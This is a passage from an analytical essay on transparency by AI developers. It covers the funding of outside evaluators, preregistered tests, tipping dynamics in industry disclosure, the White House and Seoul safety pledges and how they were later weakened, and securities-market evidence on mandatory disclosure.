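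These rules stop a developer from buying a good result, but the evaluator still wants the next contract. Suppose a yearly contract is worth $1 million, and the developer renews it nine times in ten after a favourable report and half the time after a critical one. A critical report then costs the evaluator $400,000 in expected income, even though the fee for the report is the same either way.

METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. It relies on other donors and a small contract with the European AI Office. But it uses "significant free tokens" (free use of the companies' models) and can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. Its account of the 2026 report shows that needing access can make an evaluator more accommodating even without a fee.

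Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, has never been paid for an evaluation and received nothing from AI developers as organisations in 2025. But Anthropic employees provided 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue and OpenAI employees 6 per cent, all as unrestricted donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated in November 2026. Transluce has promised to publish these shares every year and to disclose relevant funding alongside its findings. It bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. The donors have no say over its results, but without their donations, Transluce would lose more than a third of its income.

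Arena has the clearest commercial tie. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena reached $100 million in annualised revenue eight months after it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. The public casts the votes, and nothing suggests that customers can buy a higher rank. But Arena decides whether readers learn how many versions a developer tested, and the developers who might object to disclosing that number are potential customers.

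None of the four is fully independent, though METR comes closest financially. Their policies show which payments they refuse, but not whether their reports are too lenient. To check, someone would have to give the same model to paid and unpaid evaluators and compare the reports. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls the current funding "brittle and unsustainable" because many assessors are small enough to become dependent on the companies they assess. If a common fund chose the evaluators, they would not risk losing contracts by writing critical reports, but they would still need the developer's permission to see unreleased models.

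### Reporting standards and registered tests

An agreed reporting standard would expose missing information, much as a common list of tests would expose hidden results. For example, if every report had a line for the number of versions tested, readers would notice a blank and could interpret it sceptically.

Governments have paid for some of this work. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the network's document as guidance for outside evaluators whose tests score answers without direct human judgement, often by using another AI model. The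 burden of following the guidance falls on evaluators, and it gives them no right to publish what a developer wants to keep private. According to the UK AI Security Institute, government institutes have not settled how much evaluators should share or how rigid a report template should be.

Registration goes further because the developer or evaluator commits to a plan before seeing any results. *PREP-Eval v1.0* sets out a procedure in which a team records its plan in advance and later documents and justifies any departure from it. If a team registered ten versions and reported one score, readers would know that nine scores were missing. Registration mainly takes staff time. To avoid revealing an unreleased model to competitors, the team could deposit a dated plan under seal and publish it with the results.

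A developer could still run the test in secret and register only once it knew the model would do well. Registration therefore works best when an outsider holds the test questions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, splits the test prompts of its general safety benchmark into a public practice set and a private official set. Developers can't rehearse on the official set, and whoever runs it can count the attempts. Arena also knows how many private versions each developer has entered, and could easily publish the number.

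### Evidence that only some people may see

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish, so evaluators divide it into tiers of access. Maple and colleagues tested whether known tricks could make eight models produce harmful answers. They published the methods and overall results, including a rise in unsafe answers from about 11 to 19 per cent under attack. They withheld the exact prompts and code to keep them from attackers, and reserved the evidence for review by authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

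Evaluators also need confidentiality levels for developers' secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six, ranging from public information to information that only a few people inside the organisation may see. Apollo Research starts every project at its most restricted level, and staff have to justify loosening it. The evaluator usually pays for this security, and the developer can usually veto the disclosure of its own secrets.

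Tiered access lets a few people check a claim on behalf of everyone else. For its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each conclusion that draws on unpublished evidence. Readers can't check those conclusions, so they must rely on METR's judgement and independence.

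A developer's veto over what an evaluator publishes can make the results selective again, because the developer may approve reassuring evidence and block the rest. An evaluator could limit this by publishing its questions before it starts and answering each one with "confirmed", "not confirmed" or "not permitted to say". The developer would keep its secrets, but readers would see where it had used its veto.

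## How one developer's silence affects the others

A missing compute figure, test result or entry in a reporting template stands out only if other developers have published theirs. When most developers publish a number, customers and journalists learn that it exists, that companies can publish it without serious harm to themselves, and which company hasn't. Few people think to ask for a number that nobody publishes. Each developer that stops disclosing therefore makes it easier for its rivals to stop too, so disclosure can collapse across an industry even while every developer's model, costs and test results stay the same.

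### A tipping point

In this illustration with made-up numbers, eleven identical developers each decide whether to publish some fact. Publishing lowers a developer's payoff by 10, and staying silent lowers it by 3 for each of its ten rivals that publishes. A developer therefore publishes only if at least four of its rivals do.

| Developers that speak | Penalty a speaker would face if it stopped | Penalty a silent developer faces | What happens next |
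| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 30 | – | everyone keeps speaking |
| 5 | 12 | 15 | the silent ones start speaking |
| 4 | 9 | 12 | depends on who moves first |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | the speakers stop |
| 0 | – | 0 | everyone stays silent |

In the illustration, full disclosure and full silence are both stable, because no developer can gain by changing course alone. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, full silence can't last, since the developer with the best model profits from publishing even if nobody else does. The illustration leaves out that reward, which is realistic only if a lone disclosure goes unread or the disclosed fact isn't flattering. If some developers had their own reasons to publish, as IBM seems to, they could start the spread of disclosure. Four developers that always disclosed would lead the other seven to do the same, but three would not be enough.

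Each developer loses 10 under full disclosure and nothing under full silence, so all eleven would prefer that disclosure collapse. In the earlier example with five safety levels, the two strongest developers would have refused an agreement to stay silent.

### What could tip an industry

A leader that stops disclosing can cause the other developers to stop by itself if the audience mostly watches the leader. Suppose the leader gets 70 per cent of the attention paid to any smaller developer's rivals. Once the leader goes quiet, the rivals still disclosing get at most 30 per cent of that attention, so the penalty for silence falls to at most 9 and the smaller developers stop too.

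OpenAI's silence about GPT-4's compute in 2023 is the obvious case to examine, but the industry did not simply follow. Several companies published compute figures for the first time in 2024, when the transparency index team asked for them. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5 (2026)* describes OpenAI's documentation of its later models as a fragmented mixture of system cards, launch posts and web pages.

New companies that stay silent also lower the share of rivals that publish. Suppose five of the eleven developers publish and the other six never will, for reasons of their own. Each of the five sees four of its ten rivals publishing and would face a penalty of 12 if it stopped, so it continues. If two silent companies enter the market, the share falls to four in twelve, the penalty falls to 10, and the five no longer have a reason to publish.

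Public attention determines the size of the penalty for silence. If people care half as much, the maximum penalty falls from 30 to 15, and a developer will disclose only if more than two-thirds of its rivals do, up from one-third. If the maximum falls below 10, every developer goes silent. They stay silent when attention recovers, because silence doesn't look odd when nobody is disclosing. Even a brief lapse in attention could therefore have a lasting effect.

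A closer race instead raises the cost of disclosure, because each disclosure may help a rival more. At a cost of 20, a developer again needs two-thirds of its rivals to disclose before it will, and at 30 or more, full disclosure is no longer stable.

### Each developer's own costs

A simpler explanation is that each developer weighs the benefits and drawbacks of disclosure for itself, ignores what the others publish, and stops disclosing when the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Many developers can stop at the same time if the same thing happens to all of them, such as a wave of copyright lawsuits or a more valuable product to protect.

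*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how open a developer chooses to be when another firm adapts its model for a special purpose. Openness here ranges from publishing documentation to making the model free to download. Opening the model encourages the other firm to improve it, but the developer gives up licence revenue and gains only reputation in return. The paper finds that developers generally prefer to close a model as its performance rises, because a strong model earns plenty without outside improvement.

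Their formulas show how this works at the two extremes. Let a be the model's performance, and suppose that reputation is worth 80 per cent of an open model's revenue, that the developer keeps half the revenue of a closed one, and that running a closed model costs a tenth of its revenue. The other firm adds 0.45 to the performance of a fully open model and almost nothing to that of a nearly closed one. Preparing a model for open release costs a. The developer then earns

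- fully open: 0.8 × (a + 0.45) − a = 0.36 − 0.2a
- almost fully closed: 0.5a − 0.1a = 0.4a

Openness is profitable only if a is below 0.6. A regulatory penalty of 0.3 for closed models would raise that limit to 1.1. These figures simplify the result of Qiu and colleagues, who also allow for partial openness and bargaining over revenue. If every developer's models improve, the whole industry can become more closed even if no developer copies another.

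Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, add a competitor. An established developer sells its model to a company that builds an application on it, and a rival model arrives later. Public documentation and tools make the first model easier to adapt, but some of that help carries over to the rival. The established developer also knows that its customer is learning how to use its model, which makes switching harder. Its best strategy depends on how much the customer learns:

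| Customer's learning | Licence fee | Openness | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | high | full | the developer earns what it can before the customer leaves |
| Moderate | high | restricted | the customer stays, because switching is harder |
| Strong | low | greater, but partial | heavy early use keeps the customer |

A developer can therefore reduce its openness because keeping its customers has become worthwhile. Xu and colleagues motivate their model with the example of Meta, which offered its Llama models for download through 2025 but released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own apps and a paid service. They don't test their model on this example.

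They also show that a rule requiring full openness can backfire. If the rule makes switching suppliers too attractive, the developer stops trying to keep the customer and raises its fee, and the customer may then invest less in adapting the model. This applies to information that helps customers build products, but a compute total or the result of a biological-weapons test would hardly help anyone switch.

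In neither model does an audience read anything into silence, so neither can produce the two stable outcomes of the illustration.

### Withdrawn disclosures

AI21 Labs is the clearest case of a developer that disclosed figures and then stopped. Besides its compute figure, it reported in 2024 that training had used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and emitted between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. In 2025, when the index team scored a newer AI21 model, the company gave none of these figures. It was still among the index's three highest scorers, so it had not become secretive in general.

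The tipping account partly fits. Only two of the other twelve companies in the 2025 index, IBM and Writer, published compute totals. In the illustration, a share that low gives a penalty of 5, half the cost of speaking. But AI21 prepared its answers in May and June, months before the team published any company's answers, so it could judge its rivals only by what they had already released. Its own costs may also have changed because its new model was a different product, or its staff may not have done the calculation. Wan and colleagues report the change but do not explain it.

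Disclosure fell more widely on a less sensitive subject. Only about half of the companies described the stages of training and the purpose of each, a smaller share than in earlier editions. The decline included both developers that release their models' weights and developers that don't. Either imitation or a shared rise in costs could explain this common trend, since the two look the same in yearly averages.

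Temporary pushes, such as the index team's 2024 request for reports, are more informative. If that request had carried the industry past a tipping point, developers should have kept publishing compute figures afterwards. Most did not, so either the push was too small or developers lose more by publishing compute than by staying silent. They are silent even about superseded models, whose figures would help rivals least, which suggests that the penalty for silence is weak.

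To tell whether developers imitate each other or respond only to their own costs, researchers would need an event that changes some developers' disclosure without affecting the others' costs. A law that binds only the largest developers might be such an event. Smaller developers outside the law should then start publishing too if imitation matters, but not if only their own costs do. The index team could also tell a random half of the companies it contacts how many rivals have already agreed to report, though with about two dozen companies this experiment would detect only a large effect. The most direct evidence would be the penalty for withdrawing, measured in lost contracts, but developers hold that information and have little reason to share it.

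### Pledges to the White House

A voluntary pledge makes more sense in the tipping account than in the simpler one. If developers disclose only when they expect others to, a joint promise can create that expectation, and once enough of them keep it, the rest want to keep it too, even without a fine. But if disclosing costs a developer more than any penalty for silence, its promise isn't credible. Developers also share an interest in promises too vague to break, because they all save money when disclosure collapses.

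In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on what each had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 75.6 per cent of the marks, which is low for yes-or-no questions and reflects how vague the commitments were.

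The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

| What companies promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses for which their models are unsuitable | 15 |
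| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every risk on the agreed list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats to model weights | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The promises companies kept were mostly easy or good for business, such as reporting capabilities. All sixteen companies earned the point for taking part in a forum by joining the same US government consortium. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

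A score of zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish proof of what they did, and a company might have good reason to keep quiet about its defences against theft. The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. The seven that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the promises.

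The White House pledge's eight commitments also did not require companies to describe their training data or state their training compute, the subjects on which developers are most secretive. OpenAI could therefore score highest on the pledge but in the middle of the transparency index, while IBM, which scored highest on the index, scored 53 per cent on the pledge.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework that set its thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the companies were to release the details before a summit in France in early 2025.

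This promise had a date and a document that anyone could look for, and it did better than most. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025 (2025)*, companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, so the deadline probably mattered. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists where the twenty signatories stood at the end of that year:

| Status | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
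| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The tipping account has trouble explaining the six holdouts. Each could see that twelve of its nineteen fellow signatories had published, well above a third, and still did not follow. Publishing probably has different drawbacks or a different audience for them than for the large American developers. The six include all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China (2025)*.

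Publishing a framework also fulfils only part of the promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, which is close to what they promised in Seoul. Many thresholds rest on words such as "severe", with no way to measure them.

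Several frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. If one developer accepts more risk, these frameworks allow the others to do the same, so they contain a version of the tipping mechanism. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity (2026)* argues more generally that when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, competition gives others a reason to follow.

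### How the promises changed

Developers can withdraw a promise by editing the document that contains it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions of these frameworks at seven companies. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments.

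A company faces no penalty for weakening a promise if readers don't notice, and many of the changes were hard to spot. For the eight revisions that came with an explanation or list of changes, Zhu checked whether someone who read only that account would learn of each change and its direction. For 64 per cent of the changes they would not, although in about half of those cases the account did mention the general subject. Companies left 70 per cent of weakenings unclear in this way, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. OpenAI, for example, had committed to continue enabling outside research and government access. Its next version kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned this. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

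Zhu was the only human coder. Claude models from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding and the reliability checks. They disagreed with Zhu most often about whether an account was clear enough, so the 64 per cent is less certain than the general direction of the changes.

Anthropic's 2026 revision is the most relevant to tipping. The company loosened the commitments it had promised to keep whatever its competitors did, and explained at length why. Overall, it weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments and strengthened 4. A developer that speaks or holds back regardless of the others keeps the illustrated industry from collapsing, and this revision looks like the loss of such a developer. But the other large developers did not all move the same way. In their own 2026 revisions, Google DeepMind strengthened 10 commitments and weakened, removed or moved 6,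 and Meta strengthened 13 and weakened, removed or moved 11. Anthropic also does more than its rivals to make such changes visible. It has published a marked-up comparison for five of its seven revisions, though not for this one.

### The pledges of 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that it calls for independent audits, stronger internal controls and a board committee to review progress reports. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the government announced no means of enforcing it. Directors will learn from the internal progress reports whether their own company is complying, but each company's compliance can put pressure on the others only if customers and rivals know about it too.

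In December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed ten further principles, which LaCasse describes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. It is too early to assess either pledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could make such promises checkable by publishing a report, six months after signing, on what they have done about each commitment. For the September agreement, that report would be due at the end of March 2027.

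## What securities markets show about mandatory disclosure

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge to disclose pays no fine, and readers often don't notice. By contrast, the law has required companies listed on American stock exchanges to publish their accounts since 1934, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the rules. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether those rules benefited investors. Their studies form the largest body of evidence on disclosure mandates, partly because share prices quickly reflect how investors value new information.

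### Why require what firms would publish anyway

If the unravelling theorem always held, firms would already publish everything investors care about, and a mandate would change nothing. The usual arguments for a mandate therefore depend on something the theorem leaves out.

A firm's accounts also inform people who don't own its shares. An investor who reads one carmaker's accounts learns something about the demand for cars, and so about every other carmaker. Leuz and Wysocki (2015) point out in their survey, *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, that a firm weighs only its own costs and benefits. Even a small cost can therefore deter it from a disclosure that would be worthwhile for the market as a whole.

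Suppose ten firms could each publish detailed accounts at a cost of 10. Publishing raises a firm's own value by 6, and it tells investors enough about the industry to raise the value of each of the other nine firms by 1. The total benefit is 15, but the publishing firm receives only 6, so nobody publishes. If a law makes all ten publish, each firm gains 6 from its own accounts and 9 from the others', for a net gain of 5. Unlike the developer in the tipping illustration, which disclosed once enough of its rivals did, a firm here would not publish even if all nine others did, so a joint pledge would fail without enforcement.

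A mandate can also set a common format, so that investors can compare firms and don't each have to gather the same facts. And a legal duty to report in good and bad years alike can make a firm's promise to disclose bad news credible. Firms would like to make that promise, because investors would pay more for their shares if they believed it. But investors know that when a bad year comes, managers would rather say nothing.

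The last argument is that managers may not want what shareholders want. In 2002, Andrei Shleifer and Daniel Wolfenzon published a model in which insiders divert part of a firm's profit to themselves, through means such as inflated salaries or acquisitions that serve only their own ambitions. If a firm earns 110 a year and its insiders take 10, investors who want a 10 per cent return will pay 1,000 for the remaining 100 a year. A disclosure law that makes diversion riskier and cuts it to 5 would raise the price to 1,050. The price rises only once, and buyers earn 10 per cent both before and after the rise.

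The 50 that shareholders gain may be a loss to the insiders. If the insiders were keeping the money for themselves, the law has moved wealth from one group to another. If they were spending 5 a year on offices they valued at only 2, the law has also stopped a waste of 3 a year.

### The case for leaving firms alone

In 1964 the Chicago economist George Stigler published what ProMarket describes as the first serious critique of the SEC's disclosure system. Critics in this tradition argue that private contracts, backed by lawsuits and by the reputations of auditors and underwriters, already produce the right amount of disclosure. On this view, firms withhold information only if it is expensive to provide, irrelevant to the share price or useful to competitors, so a mandate either changes nothing or forces firms to publish too much. George Benston took up the argument in 1973. According to Haeberle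 and Henderson, the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel described the potential advantages of a market regime in 1984 without simply endorsing one.

These critics assume that a silent firm has a good reason for its silence, whereas a sceptical buyer would suspect it of hiding bad news. The critics' assumption is plausible when managers own most of the firm, but less so when they gain from keeping shareholders uninformed.

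Without a mandate, firms can also disclose too much. In the example of the five developers with safety levels from 20 to 100, buyers paid 300 in total regardless of which developers published, so a developer that spent money on publishing was only taking income from the others. Xue (2019), in *Essays on mandatory disclosure and enforcement*, builds on this to argue for an unusual law that makes firms report only bad news.

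Suppose firms' values range from 0 to 100, with values near 50 the most common and the number of firms falling at a constant rate towards both ends. Publishing costs 10. Without a disclosure law, firms worth more than 30 publish, because investors value a firm that doesn't publish at 20.

| Rule | Who publishes | Share of firms that publish | Value of a silent firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mandate | everyone above 30 | 82% | 20 |
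| Firms below 35 must publish | everyone below 35 or above 56 | 63% | 46 |

The mandate reduces total disclosure. Once investors know that a silent firm can't be hiding a disaster, middling firms no longer have to disclose to distinguish themselves from disastrous ones. A law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents would be roughly this kind of mandate. Xue's result depends on publishing using up society's resources, such as auditors' time. If the publisher's entire loss were somebody else's gain, Xue notes, the best law would require full disclosure. When a rival learns a developer's compute figure, the developer's loss is partly the rival's gain, so the case for limiting disclosure is weaker there.

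### The first evidence, from the 1930s

Stigler compared new share issues from before and after the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. Investors in the later issues earned about the same on average, but their returns varied less. Supporters of the laws took this as a sign that investors could now judge risky shares better. Opponents replied that the riskiest firms had stopped selling securities to the public and were raising money privately, where the rules didn't apply.

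Benston found that many firms had published accounts before any law required it, and he found little evidence of fraud in those accounts. He then compared New York Stock Exchange companies that had disclosed voluntarily with those that the law forced to start. The shares of the companies forced to disclose did not become noticeably less risky relative to the others.

Neither study could show much about cause. The laws applied to every listed company at once, so there was no unaffected group to help separate their effects from those of the Great Depression. The companies in Benston's study that had disclosed voluntarily also came under the new law, and their choice to disclose suggests that they differed from the rest in other ways.

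A more recent study of the same laws, by Robert Daines and Charles Jones, compared listed shares with shares the laws did not cover, which were traded "over the counter" (OTC), through dealers rather than on an exchange. Listed shares became more liquid, meaning investors could trade them more cheaply, but the improvement was often larger for firms that had already been disclosing the required facts. Leuz and Wysocki suggest that investors may have valued the new legal commitment more than the new information, or that the laws may not have caused the improvement.

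### The 1964 extension

Congress extended the rules to large OTC companies in 1964. This time there was a comparison group, because listed companies had been under the same rules for thirty years. In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2005) collected prices for 1,196 OTC firms from printed issues of the financial newspaper Barron's, since no electronic record existed.

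The law required companies to register with the SEC, publish regular audited accounts, send shareholders detailed statements before votes, and report insiders' holdings and trades. Some OTC firms already did the first two because they had sold securities to the public since 1936. The researchers could therefore separate firms newly subject to all four requirements from firms newly subject to only two.

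The first analysis covered the ten weeks around the SEC's announcement that a firm had begun to comply. Complying firms' shares rose about 3.5 per cent more than those of comparable listed firms. The dates differed from firm to firm, so no single market-wide event can explain the rise. Only about two-thirds of the firms expected to comply did so in the period studied, so investors still treated a filing as news.

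The 3.5 per cent excludes any gains investors had already priced in while Congress debated the law. From January 1963 to November 1965, the most affected firms gained between 11.5 and 22.1 per cent relative to matched listed firms, worth $3.2 billion to $6.2 billion in 2005 dollars. They made no unusual gain in the following year, when investors learned almost nothing new about the law. Profits at the most affected firms also grew faster than at listed firms.

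The larger estimates are less secure than the smaller one. Greenstone and colleagues calculated five versions that adjusted for how shares of different kinds normally move. Two were significant at the 1 per cent level and one at 4 per cent, but the other two only at 11 per cent, and the unadjusted gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They also say they can't tell how much of the gain was a transfer from insiders, so the figures are an upper limit on what society gained from these firms' compliance.

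Robert Battalio and colleagues challenged the result in 2011 by studying OTC firms that announced a move to the New York Stock Exchange. These firms' shares tended to rise on the announcement. If the 1964 law had already given OTC firms much of the benefit of strict disclosure, the rise should have been smaller after the law, but it did not change significantly. Their explanation is that a dealers' association had already required most OTC firms to send shareholders certified accounts every year. Leuz and Wysocki reply that an SEC mandate could still have been stricter or better enforced, but agree that the question needs evidence that doesn't depend on share returns.

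It is also unclear why these firms had not put themselves under the rules before 1964, by listing on an exchange or making a public offering of securities, if doing so would have raised their value by a tenth or more. Greenstone and colleagues suspect that insiders were benefiting from secrecy and that shareholders couldn't easily organise to stop them. The law professor Edmund Kitch, in a reply to their article, suggested that listing was expensive, or that controlling owners who did not plan to sell for years had no use for an immediate rise in price.

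Kitch also doubted that reduced diversion explains the gain. The two rules aimed most directly at insiders covered shareholder votes and insider trades, yet firms that faced only those two gained between 1.9 and 8.4 per cent over the whole period, too little to distinguish from chance. The accounts seem to have mattered more. Kitch argues that published accounts saved buyers the trouble of investigating a firm, so they would pay more for the shares. On that view, a disclosure mandate works partly by sparing buyers research, which would help a bank comparing AI models as much as an investor comparing shares.

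### Firms that left instead

The 1964 law exempted small firms, but in 1999 the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic market for small companies, began requiring every company quoted there to file with the SEC. *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) found that more than 2,600 firms, 76 per cent of that part of the market, ended up in the "Pink Sheets", a less regulated market where shares were harder to trade.

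In a third episode, the SEC amended a rule on public price quotes in September 2020. From September 2021, dealers could no longer publicly quote the shares of OTC companies that did not disclose their finances. Bartlett and Honigsberg (2025), in *When Disclosure Pays*, followed more than 3,000 securities without current disclosures.

| Rule | Typical size of newly covered firms | What they did | Share prices |
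| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1964 law | $280 million on average, $57 million median | about two-thirds began filing by late 1965 | rose 11.5–22.1% at the most affected firms |
| 1999 Bulletin Board rule | about $9 million on average | 76% were forced off the board | fell 6–25% at firms that left |
| 2021 quotation rule | not given | about a quarter began disclosing | rose 27.0% in six days at firms that did |

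*(Sizes are in 2005 dollars.)*

Firm size probably explains much of the difference between the first two rows. If filing cost a firm $200,000 a year, an investor who wanted a 10 per cent return would value that cost at $2 million. That is 22 per cent of a $9 million company and less than 1 per cent of a $280 million one. Even the small firms that stayed on the Bulletin Board and complied lost value around the rule's announcement. Their shares became easier to trade, but the benefits were smaller than the cost.

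The 2021 rule made the shares of firms that did not disclose much harder to trade. The average number of dealers making a market in them fell from nearly six to fewer than three, and the proportion of securities with both a buying and a selling price fell from roughly 90 per cent to under 15. Even so, the issuers of about three-quarters of the securities still did not disclose. Bartlett and Honigsberg infer that those firms must see large drawbacks to disclosure, and add that insiders made the choice and may not have acted in other shareholders' interest.

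The content of the disclosures hardly seemed to matter. Firms that revealed a larger loss than in their previous report still gained 19.5 per cent on average over three days. Investors may have been rewarding the commitment to disclose, as the commitment argument predicts. But the rule also let firms that disclosed keep their public quotes, so some of the gain must be relief that the shares would remain tradable. The study can't separate these two effects. It also compares firms that chose to comply with firms that chose not to.

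Many firms will leave a regulated market if the law allows it, which is the most useful finding here for designing a mandate. A company can go private, move its shares to another market or avoid selling them to the public. An AI developer can't easily avoid a rule that applies to any model sold in a large market, but it could keep a model just below the rule's threshold or use it only internally.

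### Enforcement

The European Union gives the best evidence on enforcement, because its members had to adopt the same rules but applied them differently. From 2005, listed companies in the EU had to use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules. An early study found that shares in the EU became cheaper to trade, but did not attribute this to the new standards alone, because many countries had tried to improve enforcement at the same time.

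Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, surveyed regulators and auditors in dozens of countries about whether and when enforcement had changed. Liquidity rose by 18 to 23 per cent in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, which all tightened enforcement as they adopted the IFRS accounting standards. Some created new supervisory agencies or began to inspect accounts without waiting for a complaint. Investors in the median company saved between $110,000 and $290,000 a year in trading costs. Countries that adopted the standards without tightening enforcement showed little sign of a benefit, even where courts and regulators were already strong.

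Other comparisons in the study support this explanation. Some firms had voluntarily switched to IFRS years earlier, so the mandate barely changed their accounts. Their shares also became more liquid, but only in countries that had tightened enforcement. Japan tightened enforcement in 2005 without adopting IFRS, and liquidity rose there too. The researchers caution that countries may have changed other things at the same time, such as audit rules, and that they aimed to test the standards, not to measure enforcement.

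Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2016), in *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*, studied two EU directives, on market abuse and on transparency. Member states adopted them at different times, mostly because their legislatures moved at different speeds, so the researchers could compare early adopters with late ones in the same months. Liquidity increased, especially where governments implemented the directives strictly and where securities regulation was already tough. Harmonising the rules therefore left the countries further apart than before. Leuz (2011) pointed out, about an earlier version, that the study did not measure the directives' costs, so it can't show that they were worthwhile overall.

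A pledge or an unenforced law is therefore likely to produce the most disclosure from companies that were already inclined to disclose. The transparency index and the White House commitments showed something similar.

### Effects on everyone else

If the strongest reason for a mandate is that it helps outsiders, researchers should look for gains at firms whose own disclosures did not change. In one such case, Bushee and Leuz found that Bulletin Board companies already filing with the SEC gained value and liquidity when the other companies there had to start filing, possibly because the whole market became more respectable. Leuz and Wysocki warn that this interpretation depends on whether small companies on NASDAQ, a larger exchange, were the right comparison.

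Breuer, in *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-wide Resource Allocation?*, measured effects on whole industries. European countries require private companies to publish full accounts only if they exceed certain sizes. A threshold of 50 employees covers a larger share of firms in industries that need a lot of labour than in those that rely on machines. Where the law required another 10 per cent of firms to publish, new firms entered the industry at a rate 6 per cent above average. Where it required another 10 per cent to buy an audit, entry fell by 11 per cent, because the fee is a fixed cost that hurts small entrants most.

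The extra competition did not clearly make industries more productive. Breuer suggests that newcomers learn from published accounts, while established firms lose some of their secrets and so some of their incentive to innovate. This is direct evidence that publishing helps rivals, as Verrecchia assumed. It also means that outsiders can gain from a mandate at the disclosing firm's expense.

Studies like these are rare. Leuz and Wysocki find little evidence on the causal effects of disclosure regulation and even less on its effects on outsiders, which they consider central to justifying it. A law usually follows a scandal, after which many firms try to reassure investors anyway, so researchers may credit the law with changes that the scandal caused. The law then takes effect on the same day for every firm it covers. If disclosure helps outsiders, firms the law doesn't cover aren't a clean comparison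 group, because they benefit too.

They advise lawmakers to design rules so that researchers can evaluate them afterwards. A law could start on different dates for different firms, apply only above a threshold, or begin as a pilot. Without staggered dates, nobody may learn whether the rule worked, though they seem unfair to the firms that must comply first.

In *Do the SEC's Disclosure Rules Affect Shareholder Value?*, Ryu found that about 61 per cent of the SEC's final rules moved share prices significantly, with no overall tendency to raise or lower them. Rules were more likely to raise prices after crises, and when they covered firms that outsiders knew little about, whose managers were hard to control and which had few secrets that competitors could use. Outsiders know very little about large AI developers, but these firms have many secrets that competitors could use.

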